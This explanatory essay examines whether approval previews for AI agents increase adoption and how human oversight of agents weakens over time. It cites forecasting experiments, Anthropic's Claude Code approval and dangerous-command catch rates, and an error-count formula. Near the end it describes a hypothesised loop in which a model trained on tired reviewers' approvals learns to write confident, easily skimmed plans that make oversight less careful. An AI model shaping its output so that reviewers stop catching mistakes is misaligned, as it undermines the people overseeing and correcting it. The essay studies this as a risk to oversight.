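A preview can lead a firm to give an agent more work even if the preview stops few errors. In forecasting experiments, people were far more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its answers, even by amounts too small to correct most of its mistakes. If an approval gate works the same way, a finance director may hand over more payments because a clerk can refuse them, whether or not the clerk refuses the right ones. Whether that does harm or good depends on whether the agent makes more mistakes than the staff it replaces.

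### The appeal of a little control

The research started from people's reluctance to use algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014) found that forecasters often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have seen it outperform a human. Any agent will eventually make a visible mistake, so this aversion is a problem for anyone who wants people to use agents.

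A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real students on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average, and accurate predictions earned them a bigger bonus. When participants had to use all of the model's predictions unchanged or none of them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points.

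Much smaller adjustments worked almost as well. In a second experiment, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by either 5 or 10 points and 68% when they could change them by only 2. A 2-point change can barely reduce an error of 17.5 points, so people seem to have wanted some control without caring much how useful it was. This is the best evidence for the adoption claim.

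Being able to adjust a model's predictions also made people more willing to use the model later without adjusting it. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten predictions by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to. But in the first round, people who could change the predictions freely were less accurate than people who had to accept them, and people who could change them by at most 10 points were about as accurate. Some of the difference in choices may have arisen because participants who couldn't adjust the model made no predictions of their own and so never learned how inaccurate those would have been.

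The basic result has held up in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. The share who chose to use a model was 51.1% when they couldn't change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day, but the charts had no significant effect on that choice. An approval gate offers both a display and the power to refuse, and this experiment suggests that the power to refuse attracts people more. But a chart of a model's reasoning is quite different from a preview that shows the details of a proposed action, such as a new bank account.

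These experiments differ from work in an accounts department. Participants risked only a bonus of a few dollars or pounds, and they adjusted a number rather than refusing a payment. Some people are also willing to use algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and in the first aversion experiments most participants chose the algorithm if they hadn't seen it perform. A firm that is already keen on agents has little reluctance for a preview to overcome.

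Experiments with agents give less support for an effect on trust. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, letting people edit plans or review tool calls didn't significantly change how much they said they trusted the agent. However, the redesigned display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study made people more confident about wrong answers they had accepted. How people check may also matter. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who checked an answer by reading the agent's own explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked its sources.

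### Investors and regulatory sandboxes

Supervised testing seems to reassure investors as well. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined the FCA's original sandbox for financial start-ups, which had accepted 118 firms in five groups by 2019. They compared early entrants with firms that joined later, then with similar firms that never joined, and found almost the same result both times. Firms that entered raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more, and their chance of raising any money rose by 50%.

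The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth quarter it was small and no longer statistically significant. The test period lasted six months, so much of the extra money probably arrived before investors could have known how the test had gone. They seem to have responded to the firm's admission to the sandbox, which Cornelli and colleagues compare to a stamp of approval. Admission gave them some information about the firm, because the FCA selected firms partly for genuine innovation and looked for safeguards for customers. The sandbox also helped firms with the rules, which may be why firms gained less when their chief executive had a background in financial law.

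Still, funding is a poor measure of safety. A payment app can gain customers and make money for its investors even while it sends some customers' money to the wrong people. The study did not count mistaken payments or customers' losses, and the researchers considered it too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that entering the sandbox improved firms' survival and increased patenting. These outcomes benefit firms, but their customers could still be worse off.

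### What happens to approval once people use an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it sells Claude Code and gains if customers let the agent work for longer.

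That looks a lot like the result of the third forecasting experiment, where having some control made people more willing to do without it. But there are more ordinary explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who dislike autonomous agents may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that these users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. Longer turns may also contribute, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval may work for longer and leave more time for an interruption. The strategy suits code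 better than payments, because a developer can often restore a file, but a clerk who interrupts an agent just after it has sent a Faster Payments transfer is too late to stop the payment.

Little of this activity resembles the high-stakes cases. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its wider customer base, and finance for at most a few percent. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude estimated these figures and could see only part of each customer's system.

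Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported much less favorable figures on human approval. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may contain more to disagree with, or people may look more closely at one plan than at a prompt that follows dozens of others.

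The approval rate doesn't show how often people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, compared with catch rates of 39% and 54% in the smaller experiments on agents' finished work. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

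An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify making the checker the default instead of routine prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for the checker in this test, which makes the 89% hard to judge.

None of these figures shows whether fewer people would have adopted Claude Code without approval prompts. A direct test would give the same agent to similar departments, half of them with a preview, and measure how much work each one handed over. The closest evidence Anthropic offers is its own claim, as the vendor, that business customers who use the automated checker ship about 25% more code changes, which suggests that prompts reduce use. Those customers chose to switch, so they may already have been heavier users. But approval prompts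 could plausibly win over hesitant users and then slow down regular ones.

### When more use is a good thing

A preview can also reduce use. If a clerk previewing an agent's first batch of payments finds six wrong account numbers, the finance director will probably end the trial, and should. US banks became more cautious about new AI models after a testing failure at another company, though they had no incidents themselves.

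People can also overreact to the errors they see. In the early experiments on algorithm aversion, participants abandoned algorithms that were better than the human alternative. A preview shows a reviewer every payment the agent proposes, while staff mistakes may go unnoticed in the ledger until an auditor finds them. A firm could easily drop an agent that is more accurate than its staff because the agent's errors are easier to see.

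When use does grow, the effect on errors depends on who did the work before, as in the earlier example of a firm with 3,000 invoices. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. A preview that catches 40% of those 20 errors lets 12 through. The firm trusts the agent more because of the preview and now gives it 5,000 actions a month. The agent makes 100 errors and 60 get through, five times as many as before, even though the share of actions that end in an error is still 1.2%, compared with 2% without a preview.

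Whether the firm is worse off depends on what happened to the other 4,000 actions before the handover.

| Who did the other 4,000 actions | Total errors before the handover | Total errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the work is new) | 12 | 60 |
| Staff who got 0.5% wrong | 32 | 60 |
| Staff who got 3% wrong | 132 | 60 |

For each action that moves from staff to the agent, the expected change in the number of errors is

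e × (1 − c) − h

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate and h is the staff's error rate. In this example, e × (1 − c) is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. The handover therefore reduces errors if staff were getting more than 1.2% wrong, and increases them if staff were getting less than that wrong. Those three quantities settle the direction of the change, and the number of actions only determines its size. For new work, h is zero, so every error is an extra one, and the firm has to decide whether the work is worth it.

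The catch rate may be the least stable of the three, because it can fall as the volume rises. If the same clerk has to review five times as many payments and her catch rate drops from 40% to 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, about 86 errors get through instead of 60. The handover then reduces total errors only if staff were getting more than about 1.9% of the other 4,000 actions wrong. That threshold includes the additional errors the clerk now misses in the original 1,000.

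More use clearly helped in the forecasting experiments. In the second round of the third experiment, people who relied on their own predictions were off by 24.5 points on average, compared with 17.9 for people who chose to adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 points. The two groups chose their own methods, so they may have differed in other ways, but the model alone was also much more accurate than unaided people. Staff error rates can be high in ordinary work too. Worledge and colleagues found 37 correctable errors in 100 default judgments.

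A firm that doesn't know its staff's error rate can measure it by replaying old invoices through the agent, as long as it also checks a sample of the invoices on which the agent and the staff agreed. It should also weigh errors by cost, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the staff but pays more fraudsters could lose the firm more money.

### Do agents push people out of oversight?

The formula treats the reviewer's ability as fixed. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that working with agents reduces it. Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while doing her own work. The agent produces more than she can read, so she starts approving its output quickly. Because she does less of the underlying work herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognise a mistake, and she is out of practice when a rare and serious failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne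 Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers count users' approvals as success when they train a model, approvals from tired reviewers will train it to write plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Those plans make the next reviewer less careful, and her approvals are also used in training. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

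Some of Anthropic's figures fit the argument. Use of full automatic approval doubles with experience, and testers caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions. People also seem to be less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

However, these figures measure people's behavior and don't show whether their abilities have declined. A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts may be alert again the next morning, while a lost skill would take much longer to recover. Anthropic's studies didn't follow the same people for months to measure whether they get worse at finding faults, which would be necessary to test the central claim.

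People who stop approving each action may also be supervising in other ways. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw agents in four ways: they configured the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it as it worked and reviewed the result. Approval prompts record little of this. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is less than Mitchell and colleagues want, but they were far from being pushed out altogether. Most were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so less experienced users may well supervise less.

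Hospital evidence also counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. In the New York emergency departments, the identity window was still associated with about 25% fewer wrong-patient orders after two years. But those clinicians were checking their own orders, so they kept practising the skill the check required.

Some of the displacement is a deliberate choice by the companies that make agents. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run without routine permission prompts unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. By Anthropic's figures, this makes users safer, because the automated checker caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. A firm loses little by removing a reviewer who catches 14% of errors, unless only she knows something relevant, such as that the finance director is disputing an invoice. Anthropic still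 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but they may have had little recent practice, which is what worries Mitchell and colleagues.

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep reviewers in practice. Staff would regularly do the work without the agent, write down their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, and take turns at reviewing. Managers would plant known errors and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training. The researchers acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

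They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. If this is also true of previews, vendors that judge a preview by how many customers keep it on will tend to build one that requires very little effort from users.
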